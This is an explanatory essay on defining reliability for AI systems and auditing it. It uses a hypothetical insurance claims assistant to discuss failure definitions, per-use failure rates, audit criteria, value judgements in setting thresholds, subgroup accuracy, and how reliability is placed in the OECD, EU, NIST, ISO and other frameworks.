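# Defining and Auditing the Reliability of AI Systems

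## What reliability, failure and audit mean

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a given period or number of uses, under given conditions. Engineers have long used the term for machines and software, and now also use it for artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, language models, which generate text, and agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An audit is a systematic, documented examination of evidence against criteria fixed beforehand, by someone sufficiently independent of the work. Auditing the reliability of an AI system therefore means using evidence to check a claim about how often the system fails at a stated job.

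Suppose an insurance company buys a claims assistant, an AI agent built on a language model, from a software vendor to handle claims for damage to homes. The assistant reads the customer's description, photographs and repair estimate, and looks up the policy in the insurer's database. It then proposes a payment or a refusal, or refers the claim to a human handler. It gives a reason and a confidence figure with each proposal, and a handler confirms the proposal before the insurer pays any money. The vendor's brochure describes the assistant as reliable. Nobody could check that description, because it doesn't specify what the assistant has to do, what counts as a failure, or which claims and how many of them the description applies to.

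### The parts of the definition

The usual definition of reliability comes from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, numbered TS 5723. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, quotes this definition, which describes an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a specified period and "under given conditions". The vocabulary lists reliability among fifteen example characteristics of trustworthiness, along with privacy, transparency and accountability. Other definitions exist, but this one has four parts that an auditor can specify separately: required function, failure, conditions and period.

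The phrase "as required" assumes that a requirement exists. For a steel bearing, the requirement is a drawing with tolerances. AI systems often lack such a clear specification. The handbook entry *Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, gives this as the reason why some software reliability methods do not carry over to AI. The insurer's contract might require only that the assistant assess claims "in line with the policy". Any handler would also expect it not to invent policy clauses, even if nobody had written this down.

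The requirement can cover conduct as well as results. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures, so a correct payment proposal is still a failure if the assistant opened another customer's file while preparing it. They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. This is harder to audit because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a language model writes out may be an explanation made up afterwards. Logs of the files it opened and the tools it called are stronger evidence.

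Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives a standard definition of *failure* (2015) as an event, the "loss of ability to perform as required". This suits a pump that breaks and stays broken, but an AI system may misread one claim and handle the next correctly without losing any ability. For AI, it works better to count as a failure any event in which the system does not do what the requirement demands, with the requirement settled before the test. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024, in which an airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, an error a chatbot can make while every server runs normally.

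The word "fault" causes confusion because the two traditions disagree on whether a fault is the result of a failure or its cause. In Electropedia, a failure is an event that results in a fault. In software engineering, as Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues explain, a fault is a bug in the program that causes a failure under certain conditions. A reliability auditor counts failures, whether or not anyone can find the defects behind them.

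The "given conditions" of a machine include its mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance, according to Electropedia's *reliability* (2015). For an AI system, the conditions are mostly the users, the inputs, the tools and the surrounding software. If the vendor tested the assistant on typed repair estimates, the result doesn't show how reliably it handles photographs of handwritten ones. The vendor can also make almost any reliability figure true by excluding every difficult kind of insurance claim from the conditions, but the figure is then useless to an insurer that receives those claims.

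Electropedia allows the period to be measured in any unit that fits the item, such as calendar time, operating cycles or distance, if the unit is clear. ERA's *Reliability*, an entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, explicitly lets a number of uses replace the time interval, which matters a good deal for AI.

### Reliability over time and failure per use

Engineers also use "reliability" for a number. In Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015) it is the probability that an item performs as required throughout an interval, usually on the assumption that it works at the start. When the interval runs from zero to t, the symbol is R(t), the reliability function or survival function. It starts at 1 and falls as t grows. How fast it falls depends on the hazard rate z(t), which is the rate at which failure occurs at time t among items that have not failed before then:

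R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ z(x) dx)

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, this reduces to R(t) = exp(−λt). A pump with a constant hazard rate of 0.001 per hour has about a 0.90 probability of running for 100 hours without failure, and about a 0.37 probability of running for 1,000 hours.

R(t) fits the claims assistant badly because it concerns only the time to the first failure. An idle assistant makes no mistakes however many hours pass, and a busy one can make several in a morning and keep working. Safety engineers deal with a similar case in devices that act only on demand, such as emergency valves. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that quotes an ISO technical report, gives such a device a constant probability of failure due to each actual demand. The probability of this kind of failure over any interval then depends on the number of demands, not the length of the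 interval.

Let p be the probability that the assistant fails on one claim. If p is the same for every claim and the failures are independent of one another, the probability of n claims without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.01. A branch that processes 40 claims a day then has a probability of about 0.67 of getting through a day without failure, and a branch that processes 200 has a probability of about 0.13. Reliability over one day differs fivefold even though both branches use the same assistant with the same p. Failure per use is therefore usually the better figure for AI, because a new customer with a different workload can apply it as long as the mix of claims is similar.

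Independence is the less plausible of the formula's two assumptions. An assistant that misunderstands one policy clause will get every claim under that clause wrong, so its failures cluster. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in monthly records from self-driving cars on public roads in California. For two of the four companies they studied, the counts varied two to three times as much as a standard model of independent events predicts. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, n times p, but it does make the formula's probability of a run without failures inaccurate. It also means that a short test can make a system look either more or less reliable than it is.

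Time still matters. A car in continuous motion has no natural "use", so miles or hours are better units. Updates to a model or its data can also change p from one month to the next.

### Why a count is not a rate

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures. Suppose that the insurer's northern branch used the claims assistant on 400 claims and reported 12 failures, while the southern branch used it on 3,000 claims and reported 30. The southern branch had more failures but a lower failure rate, at 1 per 100 claims compared with 3 per 100 in the north.

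The same reversal occurs in the Californian records. Pan and colleagues counted disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 and Pony AI had 43, but Waymo's cars had driven roughly 2.7 million miles and Pony AI's about 190,000. Waymo's rate was therefore lower, at 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles compared with Pony AI's 0.225. Even these rates are a limited measure of safety, because most disengagements are not crashes and the count excludes dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over.

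Collections of AI incidents from the press or public registers usually don't record exposure. They show what kinds of failure occur, but Pan and colleagues decline to estimate rates from them. A report of a failure rate should also state the unit of exposure. If the southern branch's assistant makes five tool calls per claim, its 30 failures come to 1 per 100 claims or 2 per 1,000 tool calls, and a vendor would probably prefer to report the second rate because it is lower.

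### Making the claim testable

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They draw these as a "reliability triangle". The evidence combines tests before deployment with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it is valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same.

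A definition of failure is of little help if two competent people would use it to test different things. An operational definition avoids this by stating the procedure for measuring a property. For example, "The assistant proposes the right amount" can be made operational as "The proposed amount is within €50 of the amount on which two experienced handlers agree, after each has assessed the same file without seeing the proposal." The €50 threshold is a judgement, and another insurer might choose €200. NIST also calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds. An operational definition makes that judgement explicit before the results are known.

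With these pieces the vendor can replace the word in its brochure with something like the following.

| Part of the claim | The claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Required function | Propose the payment or refusal that the policy prescribes; refer the claim to a handler if the file lacks necessary information |
| Failure | A wrong decision to pay or refuse; an amount more than €50 from the handlers' figure; a citation of a clause that is not in the policy; access to another customer's file; a proposal on an incomplete file; a referral of a complete one |
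| Operating conditions | Water-damage claims of up to €5,000, in English, through the insurer's web form; a named version of the assistant, its tools and the policy database; no deliberate attacks |
| Exposure | 10,000 consecutive claims, each counting as one use |
| Threshold | At most 1 claim with a failure per 100 claims |
| Evidence | Complete logs, and handlers' separate assessments of a random sample of the claims |

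Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and refers the matter to a person. But if every referral counted as a success, an assistant that referred every claim would have a perfect record without doing any work. This is why the row on failure includes its last item.

This claim could turn out to be false. If the handlers found failures in 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen insurance claims, the vendor would have to withdraw its claim. Twelve failures in 1,000 wouldn't settle the question, since a sample's failure rate can be slightly above the true rate by chance. The number of insurance claims a test needs depends on the threshold and on how much doubt the insurer will accept.

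### Audits and ordinary evaluations

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international reference for audit terms, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the audit criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and processes, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the right competence.

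An audit criterion is a requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence. In ISO's usage, it can be a law, a contract or an internal policy. A criterion for testing reliability has to include a measure and a threshold, such as one failure per hundred claims. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The assistant's logs and the handlers' assessments qualify, but the adjective in the brochure does not. Comparing the evidence with a criterion produces a finding of conformity or nonconformity.

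Much of an audit depends on whether the records exist. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as using such records to answer concrete questions. In one of its cases, a system extracts key information from environmental permits for a federal agency, and the questions include whether a particular run succeeded and what the average confidence was for each type of information over time. Answering them requires logs of completion states, version numbers, timestamps and confidence values. Similarly, if the insurer's logs omit which customer files the claims assistant opened, no auditor can later count the privacy failures.

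An ordinary evaluation need not meet these requirements. The vendor's engineers may run the assistant on 500 old claims, find that it gets 96 per cent right, and use the figure to choose between two versions. They can choose the measure as they go and need not reach a verdict. To turn this work into an audit, someone outside the engineering team would have to set the criteria in advance, check how the engineers chose the 500 claims, and document enough for another person to verify the finding. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, similarly uses "AI audit" only for independent evaluations against transparent criteria.

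In practice people use the word "audit" more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together. It found large gaps between these audits and those in aerospace, which use independent external auditors, follow a standard or certification framework, and test evidence at the same level as the requirement. It also found that 65.5 per cent of the documents proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. A high benchmark score for the language model inside the claims assistant would not meet the condition about levels, because the insurer's requirement concerns the whole assistant, including its database, tools and referral rule.

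Audits also differ in who conducts them. In an internal audit, the vendor's own audit staff examine the assistant, and ISO asks that they be independent of the activity under audit wherever practicable. In a customer audit, the insurer examines the vendor. In an independent audit, an outside body such as an auditing firm or a regulator carries out the examination, which sometimes leads to a certificate. Internal audits can catch problems before release, but outsiders trust them less, partly because companies rarely share the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent audits of the leading AI developers because other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". Independence alone is not enough, so the paper also calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to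 non-public information. An outside auditor who sees only the test claims the vendor has picked may well know less about the assistant than the vendor's own audit staff.

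## Can reliability be tested apart from ethical principles?

Lists of ethical principles for AI often include reliability. Australia's, for example, puts "reliability and safety" alongside fairness, privacy, accountability and four other principles. People disagree about what some of these principles require. If an auditor had to settle those disagreements before testing the insurer's claims assistant, the test might never begin. There is a fairly simple argument that the auditor doesn't have to settle them, but it assumes that other people have already made several value judgements.

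### The argument for separation

The argument has three premises:

1. An auditor judges reliability against a requirement that someone fixed beforehand.
2. Whether the system meets that requirement is a matter of fact.
3. Whether the requirement is a good one is a different question.

If these are true, an auditor can find out whether a system meets its requirement without deciding whether anyone should have wanted such a system.

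Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) propose a process for audits inside companies in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They give the example of a power plant that produces steadily while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, an AI system can pass ordinary engineering checks without meeting its developer's declared ethical expectations. They conclude that ethical compliance needs a separate governance structure, which can be part of the quality-assurance workflow but has social benefit as its goal rather than accuracy or profit.

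Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on system safety, describes a similar plant that is "reliable but unsafe" because it makes chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material. A system can also be safe but unreliable, as when workers avert an accident by departing from the procedure they were supposed to follow. Leveson explains such cases by distinguishing requirements from constraints. Requirements come from the plant's purpose, which is to produce chemicals. Constraints, such as not poisoning the neighbours, limit the acceptable ways of doing so.

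A reliability audit can still cover pollution. If the plant's owner writes an emissions limit into the requirement, every breach of the limit is a failure. The vendor's claim about the claims assistant already covers an ethical principle, privacy, because it counts opening another customer's file as a failure. The distinction is between whether a system meets a requirement and whether the requirement is right, not between technical and ethical topics.

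Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, divide the Australian list in a way that fits this reading. They treat transparency, contestability and accountability mainly as governance issues, which call for measures such as a way to challenge a decision. They compare the other five principles, which include fairness and privacy as well as reliability, to software qualities that engineers can specify and check, and they give reliability as an example of a principle that engineers can validate with numbers. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, argues that even justice can be evaluated directly once the application, its users and the affected groups are known, whereas tests of a general-purpose model have to rely on hypothetical scenarios. If he is right, reliability is easier to audit mainly because it is always defined for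 a specified job and setting, and other principles become easier to audit when the job and setting are specified for them too.

Asking about reliability separately is also useful in practice. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates on AI ethics often skip the question of whether a system works at all. One of their cases is MIDAS, an algorithm the state of Michigan used that falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. The main problem was that the accusations were false, which a debate about how to explain them or spread them evenly across the population would miss. The researchers concede that people can dispute what level of accuracy to expect, but argue that claims about performance are still often easier to measure, which makes the resulting evidence of harm hard to deny.

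### Who chooses the requirement?

The premise that reliability depends on a requirement is nearly true by definition. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Without a stated or assumed requirement, nothing could count as a failure.

Deciding where the requirement should come from is harder. Raji, Kumar and colleagues consider three sources and find each incomplete, so somebody has to choose what to require. Fitness for the intended use is a natural standard, but some intended uses are impossible. The vendor's own performance claims may be too weak to solve the buyer's problem. The expectations of everyone with a stake in the system are so broad that they bring in AI ethics in general.

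The choice of which failures to count can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the claims assistant handles 1,000 claims, overpays on 8 and underpays on 30, and makes no other mistakes. An insurer worried about its costs might count only the overpayments, which gives 0.8 failures per 100 claims and is below a threshold of 1 per 100. Customers would want to count the underpayments as well, which gives 3.8 per 100 from the same logs and exceeds the threshold.

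A defender of separation can accept all this and reply that the people who choose the metrics and thresholds can write down their decisions. The insurer's head of claims might consult customers and the regulator, define the failures in a document, sign it and answer for it. The auditor would then test the assistant against that document. Wallach and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), recommend a similar division for measuring generative AI, between defining a concept and building the instrument that measures it. Policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities can then argue about the definition, which is difficult if it is only implicit in the researchers' test code.

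This reply has some merit because it makes the €50 margin and the treatment of underpayments visible to people who might object. But a record of who chose a requirement doesn't show that they were entitled to choose it or that they chose well. An insurer could document every choice without ever asking a customer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes AI research as a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them. It argues that this excludes some groups from the process and produces systems that don't meet their needs, and that more reliable benchmarks alone won't solve the problem.

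A rule that sensible people have agreed on can also turn out badly. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) models compliance with a norm as yes or no and promotion of a value as a matter of degree. The limits set by norms may therefore exclude some very valuable behaviour, so those limits need evaluation too. For instance, the rule that the assistant must refer every incomplete file to a handler could delay an emergency payment to a family without heating, and the audit would still record the referral as a success.

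Requirements also have gaps. Zhu and colleagues argue that nobody can specify all of an AI system's goals, side effects and constraints, because such systems act with some autonomy. When the claims assistant does something that the document doesn't cover, an auditor who calls it a failure is deciding what the requirement should have been. It would be better to report such cases separately and send them to the people responsible for the requirement, who can decide what it should say before the next audit.

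### Is meeting the requirement a matter of fact?

Even if everyone accepts a complete definition of failure, there is a well-known objection to the claim that the rest is a matter of fact. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. His examples come from industrial quality control, which is close to auditing. We would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

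The same choice arises with the claims assistant. If failures are independent and the auditor checks 1,000 random claims against the threshold of 1 failure per 100, a rule that allows up to 10 failures will pass an assistant with a true rate of 1.5 per 100 about 12 per cent of the time. A rule that allows only 5 will almost never pass that assistant, but it will fail one with a true rate of 0.5 per 100, half the threshold, about 38 per cent of the time. A stricter rule therefore shifts risk from customers to the vendor. Statistical methods can measure this trade-off but can't determine which risk matters more.

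The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* reviews several philosophers' replies. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should only report the evidence, and perhaps a probability, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses. An auditor following this advice would report 12 failures in 1,000 claims and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.1 per 100, then leave the decision to the insurer. Rudner had already considered this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. His answer seems a little hasty, since a wide interval commits the auditor to much less than a verdict does. The bigger problem with Jeffrey's advice is that auditors have to reach a finding, so they can't stop at the interval.

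Isaac Levi's reply suits audits better. He observed that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference, such as a 5 per cent significance level, so they needn't weigh the consequences each time. Values may influence the choice of standard, but not each application of it. An audit can do the same if its criterion sets the number of claims and the pass rule before the test.

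Heather Douglas objected that values enter at many other points. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts often disagreed about whether a tissue sample was benign or cancerous, and they had to weigh a cautious classification against the consequences of underestimating the danger. Similarly, two insurance claims handlers may look at the same stained ceiling and disagree about whether a burst pipe or years of neglect caused it, and the assistant's failure rate depends on how the auditor treats such files.

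Douglas argues that values may legitimately help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not serve as evidence themselves. An auditor may therefore demand a larger sample because a wrongful refusal could ruin a family, but may not overlook a failure because the assistant helps most customers. The encyclopedia notes that the two roles can be hard to separate, for example when a scientist who fears one kind of error picks a statistical model that makes the opposite conclusion likely. Committing to a method before anyone sees the results reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

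The dispute is still open. In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend value-free thresholds. They argue that social values hinder the pursuit of knowledge without making the choice of threshold less arbitrary, and that the aim should be to control errors over the long run. Sterkenburg takes a middle position in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025). He argues that there are genuine epistemic (truth-related) reasons behind the design of learning algorithms, but that putting them into practice inevitably involves other value judgements.

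An audit result only needs to be factual given choices made earlier. Once the definition of failure, the sampling plan, a rule for borderline files and a pass rule are set, two competent auditors with opposite politics should reach the same finding about the same sample.

### A system that reliably does harm

Suppose the insurer orders another assistant, which estimates the lowest payment each customer will accept without complaint and proposes that amount. It succeeds on 99 claims in 100. According to the argument for separation, this assistant is highly reliable, and the more reliable it is, the more money customers lose.

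Filters might reduce the power plant's pollution without stopping it from producing electricity, but the harm the assistant does is its required function. A constraint that the assistant must pay what the policy prescribes would therefore contradict the requirement. Leveson remarks that the best way to enforce some constraints may be not to build or operate the system.

If insurance law requires fair settlements, the auditor can still audit the assistant against that law, and it would fail. The auditor can also refuse the job, or describe the function in the report so plainly that no reader mistakes reliability for approval. If no law covers the matter, though, the idea of reliability gives the auditor no reason to object. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* makes the related point that a reliable machine learning process may justify believing a system's outputs, but in high-stakes fields it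 doesn't morally justify using the system. That justification has to come from human processes around the outputs.

Most harmful requirements are probably less deliberate than this one. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most losses related to software now result from errors in the requirements. The software does what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Before the explosion at Shell Moerdijk, a chemical site in the Netherlands, features that developers had purposely included in the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control. Leveson adds that certification still assumes that losses come from unreliable components. A test against the written requirement would not catch such an error, so someone also has to compare the requirement with the hazards where the system will run.

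### High accuracy overall and low accuracy for a small group

Suppose next that the original claims assistant decides 95 per cent of all claims correctly, but only 80 per cent of those from customers who speak English as a second language. These customers submit 5 per cent of the claims.

| Customers | Claims | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English as a second language | 500 | 100 | 80% |
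| All others | 9,500 | 400 | 95.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The small group fails nearly five times as often as the others but has little effect on overall accuracy, which would drop by only one percentage point if the group's accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent.

Whether this is a reliability failure depends on what the insurer required. The assistant meets a requirement of 90 per cent accuracy across all claims, but not one of 90 per cent in each language group. There is a good case for the stricter requirement without appealing to fairness, because users and their inputs are part of the operating conditions, and a system that works under only some of the promised conditions is unreliable under the others. A second-language customer who reads "95 per cent accurate" in the brochure would also be badly misinformed about the accuracy to expect on their own claim.

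Testing for fairness also requires comparing the groups and judging whether anything justifies the difference. Reliability and fairness tests can give opposite results. An assistant with 80 per cent accuracy for everyone would miss the 90 per cent minimum but show no gap between groups. An assistant with 99 per cent accuracy for most customers and 96 per cent for the small group would meet the minimum, but the small group would have four times the failure rate. The vendor could close that gap by making the assistant less accurate for everyone else, which would improve one measure of fairness without helping any customers.

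The original case is a reliability failure if the requirement sets a minimum for the group, and it is evidence of unfairness either way. The evidence isn't conclusive, since equal accuracy can also hide unfair treatment. If the mistakes for one group were all refusals of valid claims and those for the other were all overpayments, the system could be equally accurate for both groups and still treat one unfairly. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach which found that common fairness metrics often conflate the concept of fairness with a particular way of measuring it. NIST similarly notes that a system with fairly balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

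Published guidance doesn't settle whether subgroup accuracy belongs under reliability or fairness. NIST says that accuracy measurements "may include" separate results for different data segments, but it treats harmful bias under fairness. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, from a Singapore conference on AI, calls for specifications for testing reliability to cover bias as well as average accuracy, but it also gives bias against demographic groups as a reason users might lose trust in a system.

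Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Sterkenburg recounts an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson in which regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Women ended up taking doses that were too high. A test that never separates the groups can't reveal a gap between them. Raji, Smart and colleagues describe an outside audit of facial analysis systems that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The auditors could find these differences only because they had decided to compare results by skin type and sex.

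### A tool for detecting discrimination

In some systems, upholding an ethical principle is the job itself. Leveson notes that safety is a constraint on a chemical plant but part of the mission of air traffic control. A tool that detects discrimination in hiring is a similar case, and testing its reliability seems at first to require deciding what discrimination is.

One option is to give the tool a narrower task, such as flagging every employer that selects applicants from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another. Audits of hiring software often use this rule of thumb. If an employer accepts 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.76 and the tool should flag it. Anyone can check whether it does. But another employer might accept 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, while rejecting every applicant who is visibly pregnant. The tool would be correct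 under its rule not to flag this employer, but it would miss obvious discrimination.

The auditor could instead keep the broader job and compare the tool with people. A panel of employment lawyers could judge 500 cases independently, and the auditor could count how often the tool agrees with them. If it agrees in 470, the auditor can claim that the tool matches this panel in 94 per cent of cases. To claim that it detects 94 per cent of discrimination, the auditor would need further evidence, including evidence that the panel was right.

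Philosophers call words such as "discrimination" thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dupré argues that scientists can often translate such words into neutral ones but always lose something, because people's interest in the subject is part of the meaning. The case of the pregnant applicants shows what is lost when the four-fifths rule stands in for "discrimination". Wallach and colleagues face the same difficulty with text that demeans social groups. They suggest openly debating which specific linguistic patterns to count and then counting them, which is a testable procedure. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) involves community members in defining what an evaluation of such images should measure.

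Reliability can therefore still be tested apart from ethical principles in this case, but doing so is less useful. The insurer and its customers mostly agree on what a correct payment is, so they can learn much of what they want to know about the claims assistant from a test result. Most of the disagreement about the discrimination tool is over the definition, so an audit that takes the definition as given leaves out what a buyer most needs to ask about.

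Debate can't fix some definitions. Raji, Kumar and colleagues discuss systems claimed to infer "criminality" from a person's face, and see no plausible link between the data and the target. Such a system might reproduce its training labels very consistently, but an audit could show only that it matches those labels.

### When a narrow audit passes for proof of trustworthiness

Even if reliability can be tested separately from ethical principles, the result may mislead buyers. If a claims assistant passes a reliability audit, its vendor may advertise it as trustworthy, and many buyers won't ask what the auditor left out. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary basis for trustworthiness, but adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". An assistant can therefore pass a reliability audit and still be untrustworthy because it protects privacy poorly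 or treats people unfairly.

Companies have reasons to encourage the confusion. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for auditing the fairness of language models, warns that a company might audit only the metrics on which it performs well. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) argues that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing" and that external audits need credible standards. Safety-washing doesn't require anyone to falsify data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes how people collect accurate data for one purpose and then treat it as evidence for a different claim.

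Official language may add to the problem. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the EU's AI Act as using "correct functioning" as a stand-in for trustworthiness in high-risk systems. In this sense, a system functions correctly if it meets explicit requirements derived from ethical principles, including ones on human oversight, data governance and transparency as well as accuracy. That is much broader than reliability at a single task. If a system has only been shown to be reliable at one task, a buyer who hears that it "functions correctly" could easily assume it meets all these requirements.

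A formal standard doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which analyses DNA evidence. It finds that an audit can arguably comply with the relevant standard without achieving what the standard's creators intended, so that the standard lends credibility to a poor audit. A safer report on the claims assistant would print the criteria next to the finding, name the people who set them, and list what the auditor did not examine, such as whether the policy's exclusions are fair to customers.

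## The attribute lists in AI guidance and standards compared

Auditors can choose from many lists of properties to examine. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. The best-known lists mostly use the same words, such as accuracy, robustness and safety, but arrange and define them differently. Two auditors could therefore both report on the "reliability" of the insurer's claims assistant after testing different things.

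### How the lists are built

The lists vary partly because their writers had different purposes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that broad principles help governments agree, lists organized by stage of development suit engineers, and lists organized by what can go wrong suit auditors.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, last revised its AI principles in May 2024. Five of them concern values, and none of those five has "reliability" in its heading. Under *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. There should also be ways to override, repair or decommission a system that behaves badly.

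The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, are more detailed. Under the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements, including technical robustness and safety. PANELFIT, a European project that relates the guidelines to data-protection law, lists four parts of this requirement: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The expert group added questions for developers under each part. One is whether they assessed which attacks the system could be vulnerable to, and a developer could truthfully answer yes without testing the system against any of them.

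NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and its diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for most of the others. The framework discusses accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable" instead of giving them their own headings, and it pairs resilience with security. NIST is now revising the framework.

Software engineers prefer to arrange quality attributes in trees that end in measurements. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) describes the main one, which comes from a family of ISO/IEC standards called SQuaRE. One branch runs from product quality to reliability, to maturity, and then to mean time between failures. ISO/IEC 25010, which defines the quality characteristics, also puts recoverability under reliability, and ISO/IEC 25059, which adapts the model to AI, adds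 robustness.

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, present a catalogue for assessors from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions and each dimension into risk areas. The reliability dimension has five:

- correct results on regular inputs
- robustness to corrupted or manipulated inputs
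- detection of inputs that the system was never meant to handle
- realistic estimates of uncertainty
- control of changes over time.

The catalogue sets no general thresholds because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests words from handwriting might be unacceptable in one that verifies signatures on contracts. Developers have to set and justify target values for their own application.

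The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex from the European Defence Agency, lists 47 properties in five groups. It groups them by the engineering discipline they come from, such as systems engineering, security or data management. Most entries have a definition, references and a space for metrics.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Ferrario and Hatherley trace the Act's duties for such systems back to the expert group's guidelines, but Article 15 does not keep "reliability and reproducibility" as a heading.

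Two lists from 2026 are closer to testing. Pan and colleagues organise reliability measurement into six dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability. They attach questions to each, such as whether repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome. The taxonomy from Eticas, an AI auditing firm, has ten categories of risk. It divides one of these, Reliability, into three sub-groups covering the integrity and robustness of outputs, operational resilience, and whether the system measures what it claims to measure. Eticas still labels the last two as emerging.

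The table shows where seven common attributes appear in each list. "Heading" means the top level of the list, or of the article for the AI Act, and "sub-item" means anything below it. Where a list uses a different word for roughly the same thing, that word is in brackets. ISO/IEC 22989 and TS 5723 have no row because they are vocabularies, which define words but don't arrange them.

| List | Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness | Resilience | Predictability | Safety | Security | Where reliability stands |
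|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Absent | Absent | Heading | Absent | Absent | Heading | Heading | Absent |
| EU guidelines | Sub-item | Sub-item (reproducibility) | Heading | Sub-item | Absent | Heading | Sub-item | Sub-item of technical robustness and safety |
| NIST framework | Sub-item | Absent | Sub-item | Heading | Absent | Heading | Heading | Heading, shared with validity |
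| SQuaRE, as of 2019 | Sub-item (functional correctness) | Absent | Absent | Sub-item (recoverability) | Absent | Sub-item | Heading | Heading |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Heading | Sub-item | Heading | Sub-item | Absent | Absent | Heading | Absent |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Sub-item | Sub-item (reproducibility) | Sub-item | Absent | Sub-item (uncertainty estimation) | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Defence annex | Sub-item | Sub-item (repeatability) | Sub-item | Sub-item | Sub-item | Heading | Heading | Sub-item of systems engineering |
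| Pan and colleagues | Absent | Heading | Heading | Heading (recoverability) | Heading | Heading | Absent | Subject of the whole list |
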